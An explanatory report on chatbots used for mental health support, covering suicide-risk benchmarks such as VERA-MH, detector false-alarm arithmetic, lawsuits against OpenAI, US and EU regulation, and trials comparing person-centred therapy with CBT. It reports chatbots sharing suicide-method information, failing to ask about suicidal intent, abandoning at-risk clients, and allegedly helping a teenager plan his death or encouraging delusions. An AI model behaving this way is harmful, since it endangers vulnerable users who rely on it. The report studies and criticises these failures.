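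In OpenAI's own tests, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91% in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the 9% of replies that fell short is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But OpenAI also decided what counted as acceptable, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

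### Testing a whole conversation

Many of these tests score a single reply, so they can't show whether a model would ask the man about suicide and act on his answer. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, covers the whole conversation. It was built by Spring Health, a mental health company, and the researchers who checked it against clinicians work for Spring Health and own shares in it.

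In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), one language model plays a user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model judges the conversation. The simulated user follows one of 100 profiles, of which 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The profiles also differ in how openly the person talks about suicide. The researchers recommend two conversations per profile, each with at most 30 turns.

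The judge works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, in five areas. In each area, it checks for the most serious failures first. If it finds one, it rates the chatbot as having high potential for harm in that area and moves to the next. The chatbot gets the top rating, "best practice", only if the judge finds no failures. This order helps developers act on the result because they can see which question the chatbot failed.

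In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version with ten profiles. They generated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each conversation. The table shows the most common serious failure in each area, as a percentage of the clinicians' ratings.

| Area | Most common serious failure | Ratings (%) |
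|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Missing signs of possible suicide risk | 1.5 |
| Confirming risk | Not asking whether the user was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3 |
| Guiding to human care | Not naming a crisis service open at all hours | 15.2 |
| Supportive conversation | Judging the user, or validating too much | 0.4 each |
| Keeping within AI's limits | Diagnosing the user | 10.0 |

The gap between the first two rows is the most useful result in the study. The chatbots nearly always reacted to a sign of risk, but in about half the ratings they never found out what it meant. A model that behaved this way with the unemployed man would express concern and perhaps give him a phone number, but it wouldn't ask whether he planned to kill himself, so it would have no basis for judging urgency. In 3.7% of ratings, the clinicians also found that the chatbot had shared information about possible suicide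 methods.

The clinicians agreed well on the ratings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77), and their majority view also agreed well with GPT-4o as the judge (0.81). Raters in *TherapyGym* reached only 0.23 on guided discovery. An auditor can therefore probably check how a model handles a suicidal user more reliably than how well it does CBT.

Despite the overall agreement, the four judge models Bentley and colleagues tried agreed with clinicians in only 77–85% of cases where most clinicians saw high potential for harm. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", partly because a single answer can move a rating from the top to the bottom. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together on the scoring, so outside clinicians might agree less.

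The simulated users are another weakness. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication at an average of 2.9 out of 5. How openly the users talked about suicide matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings, so it is hard to know how well VERA-MH tests a product's response to users who only hint at it. The score also excludes pop-up warnings and any handover to a person outside the chat, so a product could be safer than its score suggests.

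Belli and colleagues ran the newer version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. They reported 20 numbers for each model instead of one score, which they admit makes the models harder to compare.

### How many alarms are real

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. These figures come from OpenAI's own detection, which may miss some people at risk, and OpenAI warns that they could change considerably as its methods improve.

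Emergencies are common in total but rare as a share of conversations, and this makes them hard to detect without many false alarms. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations carry acute risk. A detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 95% of the others. Of the 100 people at risk, it catches 95 and misses 5. But 5% of the other 9,900 conversations also set it off, which adds 495 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

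95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

If only 0.15% of conversations carried acute risk, the same detector would be right about 3% of the time.

A real detector did better than the invented one. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health app, without seeing the automated results. The clinicians found suicide risk or self-harm in six (1%). A language model that reviewed the same conversations flagged 11, including all six, so 54.5% of its alarms were correct. It outperformed the invented detector mostly because its specificity was 99.2%. Its sensitivity is much less certain, because with only six real cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. A general chatbot would probably have a smaller share of users at risk than a mental health app, and therefore a larger share of false alarms.

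Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 conversations with Ash and found 80 involving suicide risk or self-harm that its separate safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself gave crisis information in 77 of them. The other three, in which it did not, all involved self-harm.

One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't respond. A therapist who had learned the code would have understood at once. VERA-MH wouldn't test this kind of memory, because each of its test conversations starts afresh.

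### What happens after an alarm

A clinician would first check each of the 590 alarms in the illustration, which would take about 49 hours at five minutes each. Most of the alarms would come from song lyrics, essays, old memories or figures of speech. The clinician would contact the remaining people, ask about plans and timing, and arrange care for those who needed it, and someone would call back the next day.

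An unsupervised model can do only part of what an emergency requires. It can ask a direct question, refuse to give dangerous information, provide a crisis number, encourage the user to tell someone nearby and keep talking. It can't see whether the user is alone or check whether they rang the number. If they close the window, it can't tell whether they have gone to bed or are in danger. The clinical guidelines that Moore and colleagues reviewed expect a therapist to have a client admitted to hospital when necessary, which a chatbot can't do by itself. A company can add staff who follow up alarms, as researchers did in a trial of the Therabot chatbot, but the model then has human oversight.

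The low share of real alarms matters less if the model first asks the person about suicidal thoughts. The question usually causes someone who isn't suicidal only a moment's awkwardness, and the answer helps to sort real alarms from false ones. The chatbots in VERA-MH's validation often failed to ask. A model that goes straight to a crisis number responds to all 590 people in the same way, and someone who gets the number after every sad remark may stop reading it.

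Some false alarms do more damage than others. A woman with undiagnosed OCD who pictures pushing a stranger onto a train track would probably set off a detector for violence. A crisis message could then seem to confirm her worst fear, that she is dangerous. A therapist would first ask whether any part of her wants to do it. A model could ask the same question, but only if it detected that the question was needed.

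### The lawsuits over deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, filed Raine v. OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death instead of getting him help. According to their complaint, OpenAI's system detected the risk and flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but no one stepped in.

Many more cases have followed. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. One of the newest concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father told KQED that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone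 of his character was bound to suffer. The words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation that filed the suit, accuses OpenAI of negligence. If the father's account is right, a detector looking for explicit statements of suicidal intent could have missed some of the danger because the conversations resembled philosophy homework.

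*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when the products were harmful, for example because they failed to discourage suicide and encouraged delusions.

As of early December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Their complaints are allegations, and lawyers choose the worst exchanges to include. The complaints can't show how often ChatGPT fails or how many people it has steered towards help. They do suggest looking for failures in long conversations with people who trusted the chatbot, which a 30-turn test with no memory can't reproduce.

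### Whether CBT makes emergencies easier to detect

Detection should be easier in structured CBT, because clients answer the same questionnaire whether or not the therapist has noticed anything. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, includes an item on thoughts of death and self-harm. If the man filled it in before each session, the model would have a reason to raise the subject even if he talked only about his dog.

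The models' main weakness is that they tend not to ask about suicide. A prompt that tells them to be non-directive could make this worse, because Rogers's method discourages questions. A developer can write an exception for emergencies, but the model has to recognise an emergency before the exception applies. A questionnaire asks about suicide whether or not the model has recognised an emergency.

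Clients may disclose more in a client-led conversation, if they have time to talk and don't feel judged, than on a questionnaire, where they can easily tick "not at all" when it isn't true. CBT's structure can also hinder the response to an emergency if the model continues with last week's homework after the client has said something alarming. The PHQ-9 screens for depression, so it could miss mania, abuse and most physical illnesses. To detect those, a model delivering CBT has to monitor the conversation as carefully as one delivering person-centred therapy.

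This is all reasoning, because no study appears to have measured whether the same model detects more emergencies with a CBT prompt than with a person-centred one. The measured results are less direct. Bentley and colleagues found that their judge model's assessments matched clinicians' more closely when users talked openly about suicide, though the groups were small. This fits the idea that hints are harder to assess, and a client who leads the conversation may only hint. A CBT prompt doesn't guarantee a good response either, since the model in Iftikhar and colleagues' study abandoned clients who mentioned suicide even though it had a CBT manual.

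A person-centred service could borrow the questionnaire and give it before the conversation starts. The client could still decide what to talk about afterwards.

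## What clinical oversight does and what the law requires

A questionnaire can show that a client is thinking about suicide, but someone still has to act on the result, and with clinical oversight a qualified person will. Software can do much of that person's measuring and recording but less of their judging, and it cannot take over their responsibility. In the United States, the rules that apply to a product depend more on what the company says it is for than on whether it has clinical oversight.

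### What software can and can't replace

Before treatment starts, a clinician decides whether the client should have it. Software can ask the client's age, score a depression questionnaire and turn away people with severe symptoms, but it can't establish what is causing the symptoms. An underactive thyroid can leave someone tired, slow and miserable, and a questionnaire might score that person much like the unemployed man. In November 2025, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members thought a clinician should evaluate patients before prescribing such a device, and check for causes such as substance use and metabolic conditions.

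Software is best at monitoring progress. A program can collect a mood score at every session, detect that someone has started using it at three in the morning, and send both facts to a clinician, but the clinician still has to read them. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts.

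If the monitoring shows that the woman on the platform asks for reassurance every evening, a supervisor could tell her therapist to stop giving it and start exposure. Software can only follow rules someone wrote in advance, such as ending a session after 45 minutes or declining to answer the same question a fifth time. These rules are useful, but they cover only the mistakes the developer expected.

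A company can also have clinicians review a sample of conversations afterwards. If they read a random 1%, the chance that they see at least one of a client's 20 conversations is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The review may improve the model for later users, but most clients whose treatment is going wrong would get no help from it.

In a crisis, software can display a phone number or alert someone. The FDA's advisers suggested a plan that the patient and clinician agree on before treatment, and a one-tap button that connects the user to emergency services or other support, though the button helps only people who press it. In the trial of Therabot, a chatbot that delivers CBT, software scanned messages for signs of a crisis, but staff also read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary.

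A company could claim this kind of oversight while employing far too few people to provide it. A committee member raised this with Chase Chick, whose company, Gray Sky AI, has a licensed counsellor intervene when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. Chick replied that regulations should require enough licensed staff for the number of users and hold those staff accountable if they can't keep up.

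Software can keep a complete record of what it wrote, which would help a court or a licensing board, but it can't be held accountable for harm because it has no licence to lose and can't pay damages. The committee didn't settle who should be accountable instead. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said liability currently tends to fall on whoever deploys the tool, not on its developer. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that FDA authorisation could make it harder for injured people to seek redress, because companies might use it to avoid liability.

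When a person uses a general chatbot alone, no clinic or health service is involved, and courts have not yet decided in the lawsuits against OpenAI whether the developer is liable.

### How much supervision an AI therapist needs

*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems for psychotherapy into five levels of ability and describes the human supervision each would need.

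| Level | What the system can do | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Provides information, but has no therapeutic skills | None specified, as it doesn't deliver therapy |
| 2. Elementary | Carries out individual techniques within one session | A therapist structures and oversees the treatment |
| 3. Integration | Connects techniques across sessions and forms a basic formulation | Continuous |
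| 4. Saturation | Delivers most of a standard treatment and asks for help when unsure | Occasional, for crises and unusual cases |
| 5. Mastery | Treats almost any case | Possibly none |

Schuster and colleagues place a plain language model at level 1, but also say a system qualifies for level 2 if it can hold a stable conversation over many turns. Current general chatbots can do this, so level 2 seems to fit them better. Therabot probably belongs between levels 2 and 3, and in its trial it had the continuous supervision that level 3 requires. A self-guided CBT app with fixed lessons would be at level 1, if it belongs in the framework at all.

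These levels describe what a system can do, but Schuster and colleagues point out that developers can give even a fairly simple system a great deal of autonomy with patients. They think a level 2 system should be a tool within therapist-led treatment. A general chatbot works without a therapist, although they think supervision might become unnecessary only at level 5, which is still hypothetical.

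The self-guided app also works alone, but it can go wrong in fewer ways because its developers can read every sentence it will show a client. Developers can therefore reduce the need for supervision by restricting what a model does, as well as by making it more capable.

A system's role is easier to restrict in CBT than in person-centred therapy. A CBT therapist can give a level 2 system one thought record or relaxation exercise to deliver and do the rest personally. Schuster and colleagues also count validating emotions as a level 2 skill, but person-centred therapy isn't a series of exercises, and following a client from week to week requires the continuity of level 3 or above.

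After Trister described the classification used for self-driving cars, the FDA's advisers agreed that an important early step would be a shared classification of how autonomous these devices are. Schuster and colleagues think the comparison with cars can mislead because, unlike riding in a self-driving car, therapy only works if the client takes an active part.

### Illinois bans it and Utah manages it

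In August 2025, Illinois enacted the first US state law to explicitly define and regulate the use of AI in psychotherapy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025). The law, called the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

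The Illinois act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioural health, so a company can't avoid the law just by leaving out diagnosis. Its examples of therapeutic communication include reflecting a client's emotions and offering empathy, which comes close to describing Rogers's method. The act is no more lenient towards a person-centred bot that calls itself a therapist than towards a CBT bot.

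In Illinois, licensed therapists may use AI for administration and for tasks such as preparing notes, but they need the client's written consent if this involves recording or transcribing sessions. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions, even if the client agrees. The act therefore bans AI therapy even when it is supervised. An arrangement like Therabot's, in which staff read every message, could well be illegal because the act has no explicit exemption for research, though a later bill in the state's General Assembly proposed a limited one.

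The act is less clear about general chatbots. It exempts self-help materials and educational resources that don't purport to offer therapy. A company that never calls its chatbot a therapist could argue that it isn't offering therapy, even to someone who talks to the chatbot about personal problems every night. If that argument succeeds, the act will prohibit the versions of chatbot therapy that involve a clinician but allow the version that doesn't.

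The ban on detecting emotions may also interfere with safety. Szoke and colleagues ask whether it covers a tool that listens to a session and warns the therapist about signs of self-harm risk. The act doesn't make this clear, so a cautious clinic might go without the warnings.

Szoke and colleagues would allow AI tools that are backed by strong evidence, provided the patient consents. They suggest adapting a standard that psychologists developed in the 1990s. It classes a treatment as "well-established" if at least two independent randomised trials, or strong single-case experiments, show that it is better than or equivalent to an established treatment. The standard applies to treatments with a manual, so it would be easier to meet for CBT than for person-centred therapy. It might be hard to meet for any language model, because the developer could replace the model before the second trial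 ends.

Utah, by contrast, has issued guidance for licensed therapists who want to use AI, including bots that talk to patients directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) advises them to obtain informed consent, prepare for emergencies and check the AI's output as often as the risk warrants. It thus supports the supervised arrangement that Illinois forbids. It covers a bot only if the patient's own therapist has recommended or prescribed it, so it doesn't address people who use a chatbot alone.

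### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that the law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. Some other software meets the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low. One example is an app that offers people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" when they feel anxious.

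Makers of regulated mental health devices generally have to support their claims with well-controlled trials and report harm after the product is on sale, whereas a wellness app can go straight to the app store. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. Each was for a specific condition, such as insomnia, and most needed a prescription. The FDA has a category for computerised behavioural therapy, which patients use under supervision for a specific diagnosis, but lists no equivalent for person-centred therapy.

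A person-centred bot may therefore avoid these checks more easily, because the company selling it can describe it as a sympathetic listener or somewhere to talk, without mentioning a disorder. A company that sells CBT for depression has promised to treat one. The same depressed person might use either product, but only the CBT company would need a trial, regardless of which product is safer.

This is only a tendency, because the legal test concerns the product's purpose rather than its method. A company can sell CBT exercises as a wellness product if it markets them for everyday stress, while a person-centred chatbot that promised to treat depression would be a medical device. Avoiding the word "depression" may not keep the chatbot from being classed as a device, since the FDA can infer a product's purpose from its design and the way the company distributes it.

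Limbic's AI voice agent delivers CBT by phone. MedTech Dive reports that it is part of TEMPO, an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. The product has reached patients with fewer checks beforehand, though the FDA knows about it and expects data.

European Union law leaves a similar gap. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing, treating or alleviating disease, and the regulation's preamble excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose when deciding whether software is a medical device, so companies in both places have the same reason to avoid naming a disorder.

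Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line sensibly. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that the two categories overlap and that vulnerable users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, argued that generative AI wellness products can be low-risk under existing guidance and don't need much stricter rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them and that they need professional care as well. Zuckerman's objection seems stronger, because a company can describe its product accurately when someone signs up but can't control what that person needs a month later.

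### What the FDA has done about AI therapists

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical language model that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who aren't in therapy. It then asked about removing the safeguards by selling the model without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, letting it diagnose and treat people who had never seen a clinician, or extending it to several conditions involving sadness.

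The advisers thought all three changes were much riskier than the prescription version, and that the last was the riskiest. They would consider sales without a prescription only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as that for supervised use. They also thought current AI couldn't reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts, all of which it would have to do for people without a diagnosis.

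Someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist has none of these safeguards. But the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting wouldn't focus on widely available AI tools, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are still outside the FDA's remit. The advisers also didn't consider a product that neither diagnoses nor claims to treat a disorder, so their conclusions are a poor guide to how the FDA would handle a person-centred bot. Jacobson urged the agency not to tie its rules rigidly to diagnoses, partly because many people have more than one disorder.

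Since then, the FDA has loosened some rules and asked for advice on others. It updated its wellness guidance to make low-risk AI products easier to sell (HBW Insight, *Makary Touts ‘AI Revolution,’ Announces Guidance Docs On Wellness Products*). In August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which isn't guidance and changes no policy. The agency received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). By September 2026, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but still none with generative AI.

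One idea in the discussion paper is to assess AI devices somewhat as regulators assess doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit models that change often, but monitoring depends on somebody noticing the harm, and a user who slowly becomes more isolated may never file a report.

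The paper also treats risk as rising when software becomes more directive or more autonomous, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By that measure, a bot that only reflects feelings would probably count as less risky than one that sets homework, if both work without clinical oversight. This resembles the argument for person-centred delivery and has the same weakness, because a bot that gradually comes to agree with the tenant about his neighbours is risky even though it is hardly directive.

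### Professional opinion and people with no other care

Professional bodies, including the NCPS in Britain, mostly want AI to assist clinicians rather than replace them. Trainum told the FDA's advisers that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment, and called for human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association noted that people use some products for purposes other than those they are marketed for. She asked for stronger evidence requirements and a public list of FDA-cleared tools, so that people can identify them.

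The usual reply is that many users have no clinician for the model to replace. Schuster and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 people in wartime Ukraine, in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had used a language model for psychological support, which would be about 1.1 million people across the population. These figures show how widespread this use is, but not how many of the people using a model had no alternative or whether it helped them.

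Lack of access to clinicians is a good reason not to ban AI therapy outright, especially if a ban removes purpose-built, supervised products and leaves people with general chatbots. It is a weaker reason to drop safeguards. A time limit, a clear statement that the user is talking to AI and a working link to a crisis line are easy to add and exclude nobody. Requiring a clinical evaluation before treatment is a harder decision. It is probably the most useful safeguard on the FDA advisers' list, but people without access to a clinician can't get one.

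The reply also doesn't apply to people who would otherwise get better care. Trainum warned that AI can divert people from treatments that work. Some of the FDA's advisers feared a further inequality, in which underserved communities get bots and everyone else gets human therapists.

None of this favours one therapy over the other, since a person with no access to care lacks both. It does suggest that either kind of chatbot could start by asking whether the user has a doctor or therapist they could see. Some people would answer inaccurately, but the question would help distinguish those with nowhere else to go from those who are putting off an appointment.

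## What treatment trials show for each therapy

For depression, human therapists get similar short-term results with person-centred therapy and CBT, but CBT seems to do somewhat better after a year. CBT programmes that people work through alone help a little, and their users are less likely to deteriorate than people in control groups. Trials of generative AI have been short, mostly small and often closely supervised. None appears to have compared a person-centred language model with one that delivers CBT.

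### The largest direct comparison

The largest trial of person-centred therapy against CBT is PRaCTICED, run in Sheffield within the ordinary NHS talking therapy service. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 510 adults with moderate or severe depression to up to 20 sessions of one of the two therapies, and reported the results in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy*. The main measure was the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

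This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is at worst slightly less effective than an established one. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of less than two points wouldn't matter clinically, so person-centred therapy would count as non-inferior if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an advantage of two points or more for CBT.

| | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|
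| Patients analysed (person-centred, CBT) | 201, 200 | 167, 152 |
| Difference in PHQ-9 score (positive favours CBT) | −0.35 | 1.73 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.53 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 3.19 |
| Patients reliably worse than at the start (person-centred, CBT) | 4, 8 | 6, 1 |

At six months, the person-centred therapy and CBT groups had both improved by about six points, and person-centred therapy met the test for non-inferiority to CBT. It did not meet the test at 12 months, when CBT had a small but statistically significant advantage. The advantage was clearest among severely depressed people who had attended at least four sessions.

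Patients waited about three months on average between screening and their first session, so the six-month result came only about three months into treatment. The 12-month result is a better test of each therapy's effect after treatment ended, but it was missing over a third of the patients, whose scores could have changed it.

The last row of the table bears on the claim that person-centred therapy does less harm when it fails. More people had got worse with CBT at six months, but more had got worse with person-centred therapy at 12 months. Six people in the person-centred group and four in the CBT group visited an emergency department for depression. All these numbers are far too small to favour either therapy. *Person-centred experiential therapy versus cognitive behavioural therapy* (2021), the published version of the paper, also records a suicide in the person-centred group, before the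 patient's first session.

The therapy in the trial was more active than the one Rogers described. It borrows from emotion-focused therapy, in which the therapist guides the client in working with feelings, and Barkham and colleagues consider this an essential part of treating depression. The trial therefore doesn't show that a model that only reflects what the user says would be effective. The counsellors' sessions averaged 39.4 out of 60 for adherence to the method, just below the pass mark of 40, while the CBT therapists comfortably passed on their own scale.

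Every patient in the trial had a diagnostic interview, and the researchers excluded people with psychosis, bipolar disorder, drug or alcohol dependence or a raised risk of suicide. Patients filled in questionnaires at every session, and their therapists had supervision. Because both groups had this clinical oversight, the trial doesn't show that person-centred therapy can do without assessment, or which of the two therapies would work better without oversight.

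BACP, the counsellors' professional body, funded the trial but had no part in running or analysing it. The 12-month result went against BACP's interests, which makes it more believable.

Records from ordinary NHS practice show similar results. *Variability in treatment effects in an English national dataset of psychological therapies* (Saxon, Broglia and colleagues, 2024) compared 11,116 patients with depression who had received either person-centred therapy or CBT. CBT had a very small overall advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, which rose to 0.30 among people with moderately severe depression who had more than ten sessions. Among the more depressed patients who stopped within five or six sessions, person-centred therapy did slightly better, but that difference was unreliable.

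These patients were not randomly assigned to a therapy. People also often stop because they feel better, so the number of sessions partly depends on how treatment went. Still, a short course of person-centred therapy doesn't seem to put people at much of a disadvantage. This matters for chatbots because many people probably use them only a few times.

### Pooled trials and researchers' loyalties

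*The efficacy of individual humanistic-experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* (Duffy, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues, 2023) pooled 17 randomised trials of these therapies, which include person-centred therapy, supportive counselling and emotion-focused therapy. The table gives effect sizes (g, in standard deviations) with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the humanistic therapies.

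| Compared with | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 0.41 (0.18 to 0.65) | 0.14 (−0.30 to 0.58) |
| Other active treatments | −0.09 (−0.26 to 0.08) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.07) |

PRaCTICED showed the same pattern, with little difference at first and an advantage for the alternatives later. Barkham worked on that trial, this review and the study of NHS records, so the three aren't fully independent. But *Research on humanistic-experiential psychotherapies* (Elliott, Watson and colleagues, 2021), whose authors come from the humanistic tradition, also found a small disadvantage of 0.19 for humanistic therapies in depression.

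Person-centred therapists have long objected that many of these trials were unfair to their approach. Researchers testing CBT often used "supportive counselling" as the control, sometimes without a clear method or properly trained counsellors. A researcher's belief that one treatment is better, called allegiance, could affect results through therapists' training, supervision or enthusiasm, even if the researcher is honest.

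There is reasonable evidence that researchers' allegiance to a therapy generally affects trial results. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covered 240 trials and found larger effects where the researchers favoured the treatment (a ratio of odds ratios of 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). CBT was the only form of therapy for which this difference wasn't significant. A 2012 meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues found that non-directive therapy for depression was as effective as other therapies after adjusting for allegiance.

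The most recent test only partly supports the objection. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 studies that compared a humanistic therapy with another kind. Most were run by people who favoured the other therapy, and only about half gave the humanistic group what the reviewers considered a genuine treatment. At follow-up, humanistic therapy had worse outcomes by about 0.37 standard deviations in studies run by people who favoured the other therapy, and by about 0.16 in the rest.

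That suggests a large bias, but the corresponding difference at the end of treatment wasn't significant. Schünemann and colleagues tested more than 20 possible influences on each outcome, so a single result at p = 0.044 could easily be chance. Using a genuine humanistic treatment made no clear difference to symptoms at either point. Allegiance probably exaggerates CBT's advantage in depression, but PRaCTICED, in which both groups of therapists were carefully trained, still found an advantage for CBT at 12 months.

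### Anxiety, trauma and other conditions

The evidence for person-centred therapy is weaker outside depression. In the studies that Schünemann and colleagues pooled, humanistic therapies did about 0.56 standard deviations worse than the alternatives for anxiety disorders at the end of treatment, compared with 0.16 for other problems. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but person-centred researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Person-Centered/Experiential Perspectives on Anxiety Difficulties* reports that clients improved a great deal during treatment but that the therapies showed "a clear inferiority to CBT". It also reports early results from a social anxiety trial, in which clients changed substantially more with emotion-focused therapy than with ordinary person-centred therapy. So therapy may be less suitable for anxiety the more purely the therapist follows the client.

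Non-directive therapy is commonly used for post-traumatic stress disorder, but that doesn't show it works as well as treatments that deal with the trauma directly. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises an earlier meta-analysis for excluding most of the trials of non-directive therapy. Leaving out trials in which a therapy may have done badly makes a review more likely to conclude that all therapies work equally well.

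Germany's scientific board for psychotherapy asks for at least three sound randomised trials in each of several groups of disorders, currently four out of 12. It concluded that humanistic therapy didn't meet this standard. The board was judging how much good evidence exists, so its conclusion doesn't prove that the therapy fails. But the conclusion is a problem for anyone who recommends a person-centred model on the grounds that it needs no diagnosis, because the therapy's chance of helping seems to depend on whether a client has, for example, depression or panic disorder.

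The depression trials are no guide for the woman on the platform, who has OCD, or the tenant who believes his neighbours are watching him. A depression trial wouldn't normally measure whether compulsions had got worse, and PRaCTICED excluded people with psychosis.

### CBT programmes with no therapist

Self-guided internet CBT provides the strongest evidence that CBT is not dangerous without a clinician. These programmes take the user through a fixed series of lessons and exercises, much like a workbook. Researchers have compared them with waiting lists, usual care and similar controls in enough trials to pool the individual participants' data and count how many people got worse.

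*Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in the Treatment of Depressive Symptoms* (Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues, 2017) pooled data on 3,876 participants from 13 trials. The programmes reduced depression a little more than the control conditions (g = 0.27). About one extra person responded to treatment for every eight who were offered a programme.

A follow-up paper, *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (2018), looked at deterioration in 3,805 participants. Symptoms got reliably worse in 5.8% of people given a programme and 9.1% of people in the control groups (odds ratio 0.62), a difference of about three people in every 100. None of the participant or study characteristics tested predicted who would deteriorate.

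The programmes gave everyone much the same lessons, with no therapist to choose them, and did more good than harm on average. This is a serious problem for the argument that CBT needs assessment and formulation to be safe. The result fits Schaeuffele and colleagues' finding that unified CBT works about as well as CBT designed for a specific disorder.

A programme can lower the overall rate of deterioration and still harm some people. If it prevented deterioration in five people out of 100 and caused it in two, the figures would show three fewer cases. The participants had volunteered for a trial and met its entry criteria, which often exclude people at high risk of suicide. They may be quite different from someone who finds an app during a crisis.

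People also tend to stop using self-guided programmes. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in England that offered 691 patients either usual GP care or usual care plus one of two computer programmes. After four months, the programmes had made no detectable difference, even though staff rang patients regularly to encourage them. Most patients completed only one or two sessions. A later pooled analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) found that adding some human guidance improved results by 0.8 points on the PHQ-9 at the end of treatment. Guidance made little difference for people with mild symptoms but helped those with worse symptoms more.

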